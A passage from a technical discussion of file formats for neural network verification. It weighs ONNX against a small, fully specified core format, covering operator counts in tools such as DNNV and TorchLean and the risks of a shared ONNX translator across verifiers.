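The strongest practical argument for ONNX is that its rivals depend on it. NNEF has an ONNX converter, Vehicle and CAISAR use ONNX for their networks, and TorchLean and the Coq project both import it. Verifier developers already have ONNX exporters and benchmarks. A product can also run the same ONNX file that the verifier reads, an advantage that *VNN-LIB 2.0* relies on.

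The argument for a small core format is that somebody can define it completely. Each operator needs a formula, a reference program and, in each verifier, a correct rule for bounds. Doing this for all of ONNX's operators would take years at the pace of SONNX's proofs. Several projects have managed with far fewer. DNNV's 31 were enough for almost every benchmark of its time, and Jolt Atlas handles GPT-2 with about 20 operations. TorchLean's developers keep their core small and add an operator only once it has a name, a shape rule and a definition.

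A core format would still need a translator from ONNX until frameworks could export to it directly. The translator's author would have to decide, for example, whether the extra cell in AveragePool counts towards the average, and no proof could show that the choice matches ONNX as long as ONNX doesn't specify the answer. If all 13 verifiers in the 2026 competition shared one translator, its author would make each such choice once for all of them. But the verifiers would also share any mistake in the translator, so comparing their verdicts would no longer reveal it.
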